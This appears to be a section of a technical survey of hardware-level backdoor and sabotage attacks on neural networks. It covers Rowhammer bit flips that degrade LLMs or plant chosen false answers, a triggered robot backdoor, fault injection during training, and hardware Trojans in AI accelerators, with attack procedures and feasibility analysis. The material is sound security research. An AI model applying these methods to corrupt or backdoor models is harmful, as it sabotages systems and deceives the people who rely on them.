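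The attacker then flips the bits at the same positions in the victim's model. One flip reduced a 4-bit Llama-2-7B from 39.5% to 23.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. A 4-bit Mistral model took 24 flips, and 8-bit models took between one and 16.

Almalky and colleagues, who also had access to test questions, aimed their attack at answer C in a multiple-choice test and report success rates of 90.14% to 100% with two to ten bit flips. It isn't clear what these rates measure, because the stated aim is to make the model choose C for every question, but the definition of success counts questions in class C that the model gets wrong. Under either reading, the attack has no trigger, so it produces a broken or biased model rather than a backdoor. The paper reports no flips on real hardware.

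Almalky and colleagues argue that the vulnerable positions stay the same after fine-tuning, but their experiments mainly change the test data, not the weights. Wang, Larson and colleagues come closer to testing this claim in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026). They selected bits in three language models and flipped the same positions in nine vision-language models built on them, whose weights can differ from the originals. They simulated one flip at a time and left open how an attacker would produce it physically.

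The effects of bit flips vary widely between models. AttentionBreaker, a method for selecting which bits to flip, picked 64 in Llama-2-7B. Only one of these flips reduced the language model's accuracy by at least half, but all 64 did so in the vision-language models built on it, which were measured on a different test. In Gemma-2-2B, none of the 64 flips the method picked reduced accuracy by even a tenth.

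Wang and colleagues also retested the selection method from *Invisible Hands*. In Llama-2-7B, 59 of its 64 candidate flips reduced the model's accuracy by less than a tenth, so a high score alone is a poor guide to which single flip will do damage. This doesn't contradict the original result, because Almalky and colleagues try several candidates and keep the harmful ones.

Some bit flips made a model give the same output, often just a line break, for more than half of its inputs. Flips this crude can work on weights the attacker has never seen. A backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact, which depends much more on the exact weights.

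### False answers to two questions

In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) give the attacker more control. They flipped bits until the model gave a false answer of their choosing to each of two questions, one about the first US president and one about the world's highest mountain.

The search uses gradients to find 100 promising flips, excluding any that would push a weight outside the normal range for its layer. It then picks one by weighing two effects:

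score = relative gain on the false answers − relative loss on unrelated questions

It repeats this until the attack works or reaches 50 flips. Changing both answers took three or four flips in Qwen3-8B, seven in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, depending on the number format. The models already assigned these false answers fairly high probabilities. In Qwen3-8B, changing the president to William Henry Harrison took one flip, but changing it to "Sakiko", a name unrelated to the question, took eight. Producing two unrelated answers together took 32.

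Guo and colleagues describe the damage to other answers as minor, but it may be larger for factual questions. After the attack, the 8-bit Qwen3-8B scored 48% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Xu and colleagues measured 70.9% for the same model before any attack. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores are 36% after the attack and 74.8% before. The comparison is rough, since Qwen3-8B scored higher on GSM8K after the *TFL* attack than Xu and colleagues found before one, so the two papers must have tested the models differently.

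The attack is selective, but it doesn't install a backdoor. An attacker with a backdoor can add the trigger to many different inputs, whereas here they can only wait for somebody to ask one of the two questions. The search even tries to preserve the model's answers to similar questions.

Guo and colleagues report running Rowhammer on real memory, unlike Xu, Almalky, Wang and their colleagues. They found 5,490,033 bits they could flip in a desktop computer's two DDR3 modules, and also tested a DDR4 module. For any given position on a page, an attacker could expect about 84 pages in the DDR3 modules to have a weak cell there that flips in the right direction, so flipping one chosen bit on a page is realistic on that machine.

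Flipping several bits on one memory page is much harder, and the main version of *TFL* may require it. This version changes only the model's last layer, where each word or word piece has its own row of weights. Flips that favour "John" over "George" must be in those words' rows, and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each row fills about two pages at 16 bits per weight. Guo and colleagues don't give separate results for a model altered by real flips, so it is unknown how much the model's answers were affected by this difficulty or by stray flips like those that damaged OneFlip's networks in the *ROBBIN* tests.

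### A robot that fails when it sees a red mug

In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) install a triggered backdoor in a large model, though only in simulation. Their targets are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The trigger is an object unrelated to the task, such as a red mug, and the backdoor is meant to make the robot fail when that object is in view.

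OneFlip computes a trigger to suit a convenient bit, whereas Zhao and colleagues start with an ordinary object as the trigger and have to build a detector for it in the network. They found that a few of the model's internal signals already indicate whether the object is present. The attack uses two connected layers separated by GELU, a function that passes positive values on almost unchanged and shrinks strongly negative ones to nearly zero.

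The selector is one output of the first layer. The model computes it separately for each small patch of the image:

z = w · h + b

Here h describes the patch, w is a set of 8,704 weights and b is a bias. The attacker flips 60 bits in w and b, choosing each flip by its effect on z. The attacker wants z to reach at least 4.5 somewhere on the mug and stay below −5 everywhere else, so that GELU lets through only the response to the mug.

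The amplifier is one weight in the second layer, which multiplies the selector's output. The attacker may flip up to eight of its 16 bits to make the robot's movements deviate as much as possible. In an invented example, the flips raise this weight from 0.02 to 50. A patch showing the mug, with z = 4.5, then adds about 225 to the next signal instead of 0.09. A background patch with z = −5 still adds almost nothing, because GELU has already reduced the −5 to about −0.000001.

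Zhao and colleagues tested two models, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, on four sets of simulated tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed before and after the flips.

| Model and task set | Mug in view: before → after | Clean scene: before → after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 97.18 → 9.86 | 97.60 → 98.00 | 90.22% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 90.02 → 1.00 | 96.20 → 96.00 | 98.68% |
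| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 96.61 → 0.00 | 99.50 → 98.50 | 98.99% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 75.50 → 2.00 | 95.00 → 94.50 | 96.84% |
| GR00T N1.7, Spatial | 95.00 → 7.50 | 96.50 → 97.00 | 92.58% |
| GR00T N1.7, Goal | 88.50 → 5.00 | 98.00 → 96.50 | 92.91% |
| GR00T N1.7, Object | 97.00 → 0.00 | 98.50 → 99.00 | 100.00% |
| GR00T N1.7, Long | 77.50 → 5.50 | 90.00 → 91.00 | 93.94% |

The backdoor's success rate, which ranged from 90.22% to 100%, is the relative fall in completed tasks with the mug in view, adjusted for any change on clean scenes. Performance on clean scenes fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The fall with the mug in view is measured from the unaltered model's performance in the same scenes, so it excludes failures that the mug causes by itself. Those failures are most common in the Long tasks, where adding the mug reduced the unaltered OpenVLA-OFT's completion rate from 95% to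 75.5%, but they also occur in the Goal tasks, where the unaltered GR00T N1.7's rate fell from 98% to 88.5%.

The backdoor also distinguishes the red mug from similar objects. In a separate test that varied the mug's colour and angle, the altered OpenVLA-OFT completed 0% to 1.85% of tasks with a red mug in view and 64.85% to 99.10% with mugs of other colours. Of the other colours, orange triggered the backdoor most often. In a test that varied the object's shape, the model completed 81.25% to 100% of tasks with other red objects in view. The attacker can't choose what the robot does instead of its task, so the backdoor offers less control than one that produces a chosen label.

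Zhao and colleagues report no flips on real memory, and their design would be extremely hard to carry out with Rowhammer. In OpenVLA-OFT, the selector's weights occupy 17,408 bytes, or five or six pages if the computer stores them in the usual order. Sixty flips would require about ten or more per page, and even two are usually too many. If the amplifier needs all eight flips, they must fall within a single 16-bit number. By the formula in the previous section, a page with 34 weak cells has about one chance in 2 × 10^24 of having weak cells at all eight required positions.

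An attacker might get around this by searching for flips spread over more pages, as the ten-flip attack on image networks did, but would still have to avoid stray flips. When Zhao and colleagues flipped 68 weight bits at random, the robot completed no tasks, with or without the mug.

### What Rowhammer has achieved on GPUs

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration of Rowhammer on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6, a type of memory common on graphics cards. Bit flips on an A6000 card lowered the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%, which damaged the models but did not give them a backdoor.

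Three more attacks followed in 2026: GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. According to *GPUThor* (2026), GDDRHammer produced 34 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer, and GeForge only 1.1 times as many. All four attacks produced no more than tens of flips per bank (a section of a memory chip), far fewer than attacks on main memory.

Such low numbers of weak cells hinder a backdoor, which needs particular bits to flip, much more than they hinder sabotage. With 30 weak cells per bank (a hypothetical figure within the reported range), an attacker would have to search about 1,100 banks to find, on average, one weak cell at a given position on a 4-kilobyte page. Larger pages would make the search longer, and half of the cells found might flip in the wrong direction.

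Whether an attacker can flip bits also depends on the card. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and found most of them vulnerable, but couldn't compromise newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. Guo and colleagues searched for their flips on A100 GPUs, which use HBM2 memory, so the GDDR6 results don't show whether an attacker could flip bits on those GPUs.

An attacker may not need to flip bits in the weights directly. GPUBreach flips bits in the tables that control which program can use which part of the GPU's memory, then takes over the whole computer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it can also lower a model's accuracy and steal cryptographic keys. A heise online news report, *GPUBreach*, adds that GDDRHammer can't take over the computer in this way, and that GeForge can do so only if the owner has switched off the IOMMU, which limits the GPU's access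 to main memory.

Someone with that much control could probably overwrite any of a model's weights without needing a weak memory cell in the right place. They could then apply a malicious model supplier's methods, such as editing weights by hand, to the copy in memory. This seems a more plausible way to backdoor a large language model than flipping dozens of specific bits in its weights, but none of these reports describes anyone doing it.

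On a GPU, co-location means that the attacker's program runs on the same card as the model. The attacker therefore needs either a card that the owner shares between users or another way to get code onto it. An owner can block the easiest route by giving each customer a whole GPU.

*GPUThor* reports that error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair small errors, was enough to stop the first four attacks. NVIDIA recommends turning it on, but Tom's Hardware notes that it slows the card, reduces usable memory and isn't available on every GPU. *GPUThor* also presents an attack aimed at GPUs with error correction, so turning it on may no longer be enough.

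The way large models use memory may also make these attacks harder. Many large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the weights for each input and may move the rest in and out of memory. Xu and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to find a particular weight and keep it altered. They tested only models that use all their weights for every input, so it is still unclear how well such attacks work on mixture-of-experts models.

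## Faults during training that leave a lasting backdoor

When a memory fault backdoors a model already in use, the owner can remove the backdoor by loading a clean copy from disk. During training there is no finished copy to go back to. The training program keeps adjusting the weights and saves the final ones, so the effect of a brief fault can end up in the model file and in every later copy.

A fault during training can leave a lasting backdoor in two ways. It may corrupt the network's calculations on certain examples, so that the training algorithm fits the weights to the corrupted results. Or it may change a weight directly, and much of that change may survive because each later update is small. However, if a change makes the network worse on clean examples, later updates tend to reverse it, and even a harmless change may fade. The attacker therefore needs a change that training on clean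 examples is unlikely to undo.

### Forcing neurons to zero for one class

In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) proposed what they believed was the first fault attack on training that an attacker could exploit later without causing further faults. The attack targets ReLU, a function many networks apply to each neuron's output. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a fault makes the processor skip a jump instruction in this calculation, the output is zero whatever the input.

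Suppose an attacker wants a digit classifier to label chosen images "8". Without altering any training images or labels, they force some or all of the ReLUs in one layer to zero whenever the network trains on an 8 from a chosen half of the 8s. They leave the other half alone so that the network still learns to recognise real 8s.

A simplified network shows what the training algorithm learns from this. Let the attacked layer feed directly into the score for each label:

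score for "8" = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the layer's outputs, w₁, w₂ and so on are weights, and b is the label's bias. When the faults set every h to zero, only b is left. The algorithm can then reduce the error only by raising the bias for "8" above the biases for the other digits. For example, the bias for "8" might end at 4 and the others at 0. The network still labels an ordinary 3 correctly because the layer's outputs outweigh that difference, for example by adding 10 to the score for "3" and taking 2 from the score for "8". But if an image makes every output in the layer zero, the network labels it "8".

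### Why constraint solving doesn't scale

The attacker still has to find such images. A ReLU outputs zero when its input is zero or negative, so the image x must satisfy one inequality for every attacked neuron j:

wⱼ · x + bⱼ ≤ 0

An all-black image often comes close, but a defender could easily block it. Breier and colleagues therefore also required each image to resemble an icon, such as a picture of a plane. They allowed every pixel to differ from the icon by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a loose limit, and the resulting images look like icons covered in noise.

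The attack was tested on MNIST with a small network that had 128 neurons in the attacked layer. The solver found an image in all but 34 of 1,200 cases. When at least 25 neurons were attacked, 60% to 100% of the computed images received the target label. Accuracy on clean images was between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% for a normally trained network.

A convolutional network was harder to attack because it applies each filter to many overlapping patches of the image. One pixel therefore appears in several inequalities, which can contradict each other. The test network had five filters. Attacking one gave a success rate of 66%, and attacking two gave 100%, but with three or more the solver found no image. Deeper layers are even harder to attack, because their inputs have already passed through other ReLUs and the inequalities are no longer linear. Breier and colleagues didn't try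 to solve that case.

Tests of similar images on unaltered networks give a rough idea of how often the trigger alone would work. In most tests, between a third and two-thirds of the twelve images received the same label. When the images had to silence all 128 neurons, all twelve received the same label. The favoured label was usually 5 or 8, so an attacker who chose one of those as the target might have succeeded fairly often without any faults. The convolutional test used only 8 as the target.

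Breier and colleagues point out that the unaltered networks had little confidence in these answers. However, most of the confidence figures they give are below 10%, which is impossible if confidence means probability, because the most likely of ten classes must have a probability of at least 10%.

### DeepBaR replaces the solver with gradient descent

Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues (2024), in *DeepBaR*, kept the same kind of fault but changed how the attacker finds the images. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture x and repeatedly adjusts a copy x′ to reduce this total:

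loss = (distance of the attacked layer's outputs from zero) + (1 − SSIM(x′, x))

SSIM measures how similar two pictures look and equals 1 when they are identical. The first term pushes the layer towards the state that the faults produced in training, and the second keeps the changes hard to see. Gradient descent can work through many non-linear layers. It can also return an image that only comes close to silencing the layer, whereas the solver had to satisfy every inequality.

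The experiments continued the training of three published ImageNet networks. The faults zeroed all the ReLUs in one layer for 90% of the pictures in the target class. The table gives average results for three target classes when the attacked layer was near the end of the network.

| Network | Passes through the data with faults | Attack success rate | Success with more than 10% confidence | Clean accuracy before → after |
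|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1 | 98.30% | 97.06% | 72.38% → 72.33% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 70.35% | 46.46% | 76.13% → 74.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 97.94% | 90.72% | 76.13% → 75.18% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | 3.80% | 0% | 74.43% → 73.46% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | 88.94% | 0% | 74.43% → 74.47% |

The DenseNet-121 result is weaker than its headline figure suggests, because the network never gave the target class a probability above 10%. An application that ignores uncertain answers would reject all of these images. The success rate also depends heavily on which layer is attacked, and was only 6.94% for an early layer of VGG-19.

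As a countermeasure, Martínez-Mejía and colleagues tried adversarial retraining, which teaches the network the correct labels for the attacker's images. They fine-tuned a backdoored VGG-19 on 1,000 of these images and 34,745 ordinary ones, which reduced the attack's success rate to 5.33%. They tested only one network and one target class, too few to support their claim that the method works regardless of architecture. They also seem to have tested the retrained network on images computed for the network before retraining. An attacker who obtained the new weights could compute new images, and the paper doesn't report how well those would work.

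### A backdoor or an aid to adversarial examples?

In DeepBaR, the attacker uses the finished model's weights to compute a separate change for each picture, instead of adding one fixed pattern to any picture. An attacker can make adversarial examples the same way without interfering with training.

The distinction depends on what an unaltered network does with the same images. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues require in their definitions that the unaltered network give the altered image its original label, but they report no results for this check. Their comparison with an ordinary adversarial attack doesn't support their case either, because that attack succeeded without any faults 99.33% of the time on VGG-19 and 99.16% on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Those rates are about one percentage point higher than DeepBaR's best results on VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and about ten points higher on DenseNet-121.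 The ordinary attack's images had more visible noise than DeepBaR's and took over 1,000 steps to compute, compared with at most 200.

The faults do seem to have some effect, since the same image search succeeded on DenseNet-121 3.80% of the time after one pass of faulted training and 88.94% after ten. But the search only tries to silence a layer. Someone who has the weights could search directly for an image that receives the target label, which usually works on unaltered networks too. DeepBaR is therefore better described as an aid to adversarial examples than as a backdoor in the sense used here. FooBaR is a borderline case because its images must also be computed one by one, but it at least includes a test on unaltered networks.

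### Nobody skipped an instruction

Both teams simulated the faults with training code that replaced the chosen outputs with zeros, and neither disturbed a real processor. The evidence that such faults are possible comes from a 2018 laboratory experiment, which Breier and colleagues cite, where researchers used a laser to corrupt activation functions in an already trained network. Other researchers have remotely made ARM processors skip instructions by misusing the software controls for voltage and clock speed.

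A simulation can zero exactly the intended outputs every time, but a physical attacker would need a very large number of faults to do the same. MNIST contains about 5,900 training pictures of the digit 8, so attacking 25 neurons for half of them takes roughly 73,000 skipped instructions per pass through the training data, if each ReLU needs its own skip. For DeepBaR, the last convolutional layer of VGG-19 has 100,352 outputs per picture, and an ImageNet class has up to 1,300 training pictures. Zeroing that layer for 90% of them would take up to about 117 million skips per pass.

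These are rough estimates. Modern software often processes many values with one instruction, which would reduce the number of faults needed, but such code may contain no jump to skip. Either way, Martínez-Mejía and colleagues remark that the attack needs few faults because one pass can be enough, which is true only when counting passes rather than individual faults.

### DeepVenom flips weights during fine-tuning

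Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues used real hardware faults in *DeepVenom* (2024). The victim downloads a clean public model, replaces its last layer with a new one for a different task, and fine-tunes all the weights on clean data. The attacker runs a program on the same machine and uses Rowhammer to flip bits in the weights.

Planting a backdoor through faults during training is difficult because the attacker can't see the weights, which change at every step. When TBT and ProFlip, two earlier bit-flip attacks, were applied to models during fine-tuning, 40% to 49% of the selected bits no longer had the value the attack depended on. On a vision transformer, these attacks succeeded at most about 2% of the time.

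DeepVenom solves this with a rehearsal. The attacker fine-tunes five copies of the public model, each with a different random last layer, and uses them to plan the attack:

1. They find neurons just before the last layer that respond more strongly to the target class than to other classes.
2. They compute a trigger, a patch in the corner of the picture, that activates these neurons in all five copies.
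3. They choose bit flips that strengthen this response in every copy while keeping clean accuracy high.

The attacker considers only the three lowest exponent bits of each weight. Fine-tuning changes weights so little that these bits usually keep their value, while the fraction bits change about half the time. Turning one of the three from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2, 4 or 16. If a weight is 0.30 in the attacker's copy and 0.31 in the victim's, flipping the second-lowest exponent bit changes them to 1.20 and 1.24. The attacker therefore gets nearly the same effect without knowing the victim's exact weight.

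Further fine-tuning then weakens the backdoor. After a single round of flips, success had fallen to 51.5% for VGG16 and 36.5% for ResNet50 by the end of training. The attacker therefore checks the rehearsal copies every 100 training steps and plans more flips whenever success drops below 97%. The first round takes the most flips, and later ones often need only one or two. Cai and colleagues report these results for the victim's finished model:

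| Model and fine-tuning data | Bit flips | Trigger only | Trigger and flips | Clean accuracy without → with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, German traffic signs | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% | 99.8% → 99.8% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% | 80.3% → 80.2% |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% | 92.1% → 92.1% |
| ResNet50, satellite images | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% | 98.4% → 98.3% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% | 85.8% → 85.5% |

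The average success rate is 97.8%, but on three of the five models the patch succeeds about half the time without any flips. The flips add between 41 and 96 percentage points. After several rounds of flips, the backdoor also lasted through further fine-tuning on clean data in the two models tested, where success fell by at most 1.3%.

The attack is less reliable when the victim's training differs from the attacker's rehearsal. With another training algorithm and a higher learning rate, success on the SVHN model fell to 58.0%, barely above the 53.5% the trigger achieved alone under the standard settings. Keeping each weight within its layer's original range during training cut success to 17.7% for VGG16 and 61.7% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. An attacker who planned for this limit raised success back above 91%, but needed 52 flips instead of 19 for VGG16 and 46 instead of 15 for ResNet18.

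Cai and colleagues carried out the attack on machines with DDR3 and DDR4 memory, where more than 99% of attempted flips worked. They don't report how many unintended flips occurred, though such flips seriously damaged 32-bit networks in the *ROBBIN* tests. They tested the hardware attack only on fine-tuning on an ordinary processor. For a GPU, they changed the bits in software and got success rates within 1.4% of the originals.

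### No altered examples, but some knowledge of the data

The original DeepVenom paper describes an attack that flips bits with Rowhammer and leaves the victim's training data clean. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues describe it correctly in their text, but their table comparing it with DeepBaR mistakenly lists it as tampering with training data. The attacker does need a sample of the victim's data for the rehearsal, 5% by default. With 3%, the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on the two models tested, but with 1% it succeeded less than half the time.

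DeepBaR's image search needs no access to the training data, and it worked about as well on paintings as on ImageNet pictures. The faults do require some access, although the same table lists the attack as needing none. The attacker must cause them only while the network is processing an example of the target class, so they must know which example the processor is working on. Breier and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the attacker can watch the training inputs. In DeepBaR's experiments, each batch contained 64 pictures from 1,000 classes, so a picture of the target class would appear in roughly one batch in 16. The attacker would have to disturb the calculations for that picture without affecting the other 63.

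*WBP*, a later attack by Cai, Zhang and colleagues, doesn't require the victim's data. The attacker chooses which bits to flip using only the public model and some data of the kind it was first trained on. They report an average success rate of 99.3% with as few as 11 flips, without knowing the victim's task, but the attacker can't choose which wrong label the model gives. The paper's table of requirements lists four items, such as poisoned inputs and control of training, and marks none as necessary for *WBP*. The table omits the attack's need for a shared machine and vulnerable memory.

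| | Data poisoner | FooBaR and DeepBaR | DeepVenom | WBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alters training examples | yes | no | no | no |
| Must know about the victim's data | often nothing | which examples belong to the target class, as the network processes them | the task and a few percent of the data | nothing |
| Timing | any time before the victim collects the data | exact, for every faulted example | approximate, over several rounds | during fine-tuning |
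| Presence during training | none | able to disturb the processor | program on the same machine | program on the same machine |
| Needs the finished weights | no | yes, to compute each image | no | no |

DeepVenom needs much less precise timing than DeepBaR because a flipped weight affects every later example, whatever its class. For two of the models, starting the attack at almost any point in the first 90% of fine-tuning changed the success rate by less than two percentage points. The attacker must still be on the machine during fine-tuning, and some of the runs tested lasted only two passes through the data. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy warned that its assumptions about sharing a machine, having part of the dataset and knowing the approximate timing "could be hard to satisfy in practice". By contrast, an attacker can poison a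 web page months before training starts, without needing to know which machine the victim uses.

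## Backdoors built into the chip, and backdoors triggered by the choice of chip

Someone who designs or manufactures a chip can build in exactly the error they want, whereas an attacker who uses Rowhammer can only exploit memory cells that happen to be weak. A malicious circuit built into a chip is called a hardware Trojan, and it has two parts. One detects an activating condition, which the attacker makes rare so that the chip passes ordinary tests. The other, the payload, then changes what the chip does. According to *CITADEL* (2026), attackers can insert a Trojan at various stages, from the first written description of a circuit to its manufacture.

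In hardware papers, "trigger" can mean any condition that activates a Trojan, including a counter reaching a set value. A hardware Trojan gives a neural network a backdoor only if its trigger is of a narrower kind, a pattern in the network's input.

### A circuit that recognises one input

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, were among the first to propose Trojans for neural networks. Their attacker works in the supply chain of a chip built for one trained network, and so knows the architecture and every weight, but not the training or test data. The designer may even have wired the weights into the circuit.

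The attacker leaves the weights alone and alters operations inside one layer:

1. They choose an input that will activate the Trojan and calculate the values it produces inside the network.
2. They look for a small change to the layer's outputs that makes the remaining layers give a wrong answer.
3. They design a circuit that recognises the values from step 1 and then makes the change from step 2.

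If H stands for the layer's normal outputs and p for the change, the attacker wants:

F_rest(H + p) = t

Here F_rest is the part of the network after the altered layer, and t is the attacker's label. This is the same problem as making an adversarial example, except that the attacker alters values inside the network instead of altering the picture. Clements and Lao adapted an existing adversarial method to repeatedly change whichever neuron has the most useful effect, for the attacker, on the labels' scores.

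The tests used seven-layer networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker wanted either a particular wrong label or any wrong label, and the chosen input was either a random image or a picture from the test set. In some networks the altered outputs had to stay between −1 and 1, and in others they had no fixed upper limit. The attack worked on 95% to 100% of the chosen inputs, and predictions on the test data never changed.

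The paper's headline result is that the attacker had to alter only 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer of the MNIST network, or about two out of 5,880. According to the abstract, this was enough to produce a specified label, but the results table lists the figure for attacks in which any wrong label counted as success. Producing a specified label required altering 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. In the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network, attacks using a test picture altered more than 200 neurons.

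Clements and Lao ran these tests in software and only sketched the circuits. Their Trojan also responds to one complete input, whereas a backdoor's trigger works on many inputs. The unchanged test predictions are therefore weak evidence of stealth, because a circuit that is activated by one picture should not change the predictions for others.

### Why a general-purpose chip needs a small backdoor

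Most AI accelerators, chips designed to speed up neural-network calculations, aren't built for one network. Often the model doesn't exist yet when the manufacturer makes the chip. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues therefore designed a Trojan that the attacker installs empty and programs later. In their example, a car's sign-recognition system reads a stop sign as "right of way" when the sign carries a trigger.

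An accelerator usually can't hold a whole model, so it receives the weights in pieces from the computer's main memory. The Trojan has even less room, because each replacement weight it stores makes the malicious circuit larger. The attacker therefore needs a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible. If θ is the original set of weights and δ the changes, the problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖₀, subject to f(x; θ + δ) = "stop" and f(x + trigger; θ + δ) = "right of way"

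Here ‖δ‖₀ is the number of weights changed, and x is any picture of a stop sign. Warnecke and colleagues change only the network's last layer and compute a trigger that strongly excites one neuron feeding into it, so most of the necessary changes fall on that neuron's connections. They add a penalty to the training loss to discourage other changes, then keep only the largest changes.

The obvious penalty is on the number of changed weights, but this leads training to make very large changes to a few weights, which causes problems when the accelerator uses quantised weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1 and the quantiser divides this range into 255 steps. A weight of 0.5 is then about 64 steps above zero. If the backdoor raises a single weight to 10, the range becomes −1 to 10, the steps get larger, and 0.5 is only about 12 steps above zero. Changing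 one weight therefore changes the stored value of nearly every other weight.

Penalising the total size of the changes avoids this. The table shows how many weights had to change for a 90% success rate in VGG-16, an image network trained on German traffic signs. The earlier method, an attack by Liu and colleagues, also relies on exciting one neuron.

| Share of the image covered by the trigger | Earlier method | Penalty on number of changes | The same, after quantisation | Penalty on size of changes |
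|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 1,339 | 139 | 43,739 | 617 |
| 2.25% | 1,092 | 13 | 43,739 | 80 |
| 4.00% | 87 | 3 | 43,739 | 63 |
| 6.25% | 60 | 2 | 43,739 | 7 |

Quantisation caused no extra changes with the earlier method or with the penalty on size. A larger trigger reduces the number of changes because it excites the neuron more strongly, but is easier to see on a real sign.

### How the dormant Trojan works

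The attack has four stages:

1. During design or manufacture, the attacker adds a circuit with a small empty memory and a way to fill it later.
2. Once the chip is in use, the attacker extracts the model from a device and computes the backdoor. They don't need the training data. Warnecke and colleagues used 30 photographs of stop signs that they had taken themselves.
3. The attacker loads the replacement weights into the circuit, for example through a remote software update or during a visit to a workshop.
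4. When the car runs its sign-recognition model, the circuit replaces the chosen weights as they enter the accelerator.

The model file and its copy in main memory never change, so checking either would not reveal the backdoor. An attacker could also put the dormant circuit into every car in a product range and program it in only a few.

Warnecke and colleagues describe the Trojan as active only while the target model is running. In their demonstration, the circuit identifies the weights to replace by their location in main memory. It would presumably also replace weights in another model stored at the same location, probably harming that model's accuracy, so a practical Trojan might need a more reliable way to identify its target.

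They built the circuit into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, using the trigger that covered 6.25% of the image. Before quantisation, seven weight changes had been enough for a 90% success rate. On the accelerator, the attack succeeded 78.15% of the time with 30 changes, and beyond 40 the rate levelled off at 83%.

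With the backdoor, clean accuracy was about 94%. The original model scored 97.43% before quantisation and 94.49% after it, so the backdoor itself reduced accuracy very little. The Trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and didn't slow it down.

Warnecke and colleagues give 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters. That percentage fits only the last layer, which has about 44,000 weights. VGG-16 has many millions, so the true share is far smaller. They also don't discuss the trigger-only rate, although they compute their trigger to activate a neuron that already exists in the unaltered network.

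### Three kinds of access

This attack avoids the main difficulty of Rowhammer because the attacker can set the chosen weights to any values the chip can store. However, it requires more kinds of access than any other attack covered so far.

The attacker first needs a position in chip design or manufacture, which could be that of the designer, a supplier of ready-made circuit designs, the manufacturer, or someone who intercepts the design files. Later, they need the target model's exact weights and access to the device, in person or remotely, to program the Trojan. Someone must also put the trigger on the sign. Different people can do these jobs, and one dishonest supplier may be enough for the first.

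Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for governments and multinational companies. Their demonstration leaves out one difficult part, a separate channel for programming the replacement weights. They used an FPGA, which is reconfigurable, so they could load the weights by updating its configuration. A chip with fixed circuits would need the separate channel, and the attacker would have to hide it as well.

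### Splitting the backdoor between model and chip

In Warnecke and colleagues' attack, the chip turns a clean model into a backdoored one. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. The altered model recognises the trigger but still gives the correct answer, and a Trojan in the chip produces the wrong answer.

The attacker edits one to three neurons so that they respond strongly to the trigger, a 3×3 square. In the simplest version, the neuron's value is negative for clean images and positive for triggered ones, so the circuit can tell them apart by reading the sign bit. When the trigger is present, the circuit adds to the exponent bits of the target label's score until that score is the highest.

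Ordinary data poisoning doesn't produce a neuron that separates clean and triggered images this clearly. A circuit for a poisoned model would have to monitor many neurons, which would make it larger and easier to find. Amgain and colleagues make the same objection to earlier designs, such as Clements and Lao's. These designs compare a set of internal values with a stored pattern, but different images with the same trigger produce different internal values, so adapting such a circuit to a real backdoor would make it more complex.

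Across four image datasets, the altered models gave the target label to at most 0.6% of triggered images on hardware without the Trojan. With the Trojan, the one-neuron versions succeeded 100% of the time and the three-neuron versions between 93% and 100%. The changes to the model lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points. The added circuit took up no more than 0.1% of the chip's area and raised power use by up to 3.4% on the smallest accelerator design and by far less on the others. The area and power figures come from design software, not a manufactured chip.

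The attacker must be a hardware supplier who also controls how the model runs on the chip. In one scenario, the victim downloads a model that the attacker has already altered and gives it to the same attacker to install. In the other, the victim trains a clean model and the supplier alters it while preparing it for the chip. Customers commonly send their models to suppliers for this preparation, so the supplier doesn't have to extract the weights from a device. About 100 sample images are enough to calibrate the three-neuron version.

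Amgain and colleagues cite research that found backdoors in military-grade FPGAs, so malicious or undocumented chip functions are not purely theoretical. They acknowledge that nobody has observed widespread incidents of this kind in deep-learning accelerators.

### Trojans that ignore the input

A Trojan circuit can also activate after a set number of predictions. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) builds such a Trojan by altering FINN, an open-source tool that converts a trained network into a circuit design for an FPGA. The attacker needs neither the victim's model nor the data.

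The added circuit counts predictions and alters the final scores on every fifth one, or on all of them from the fifth onwards. Forcing every fifth prediction into one class reduced accuracy on MNIST from 92.96% to 76.20%, and forcing all of them from the fifth onwards reduced it to 10.12%, the level of guessing. FINN's own check missed the Trojan because it tests one input at a time and resets the circuit after each test, so the count never reaches five.

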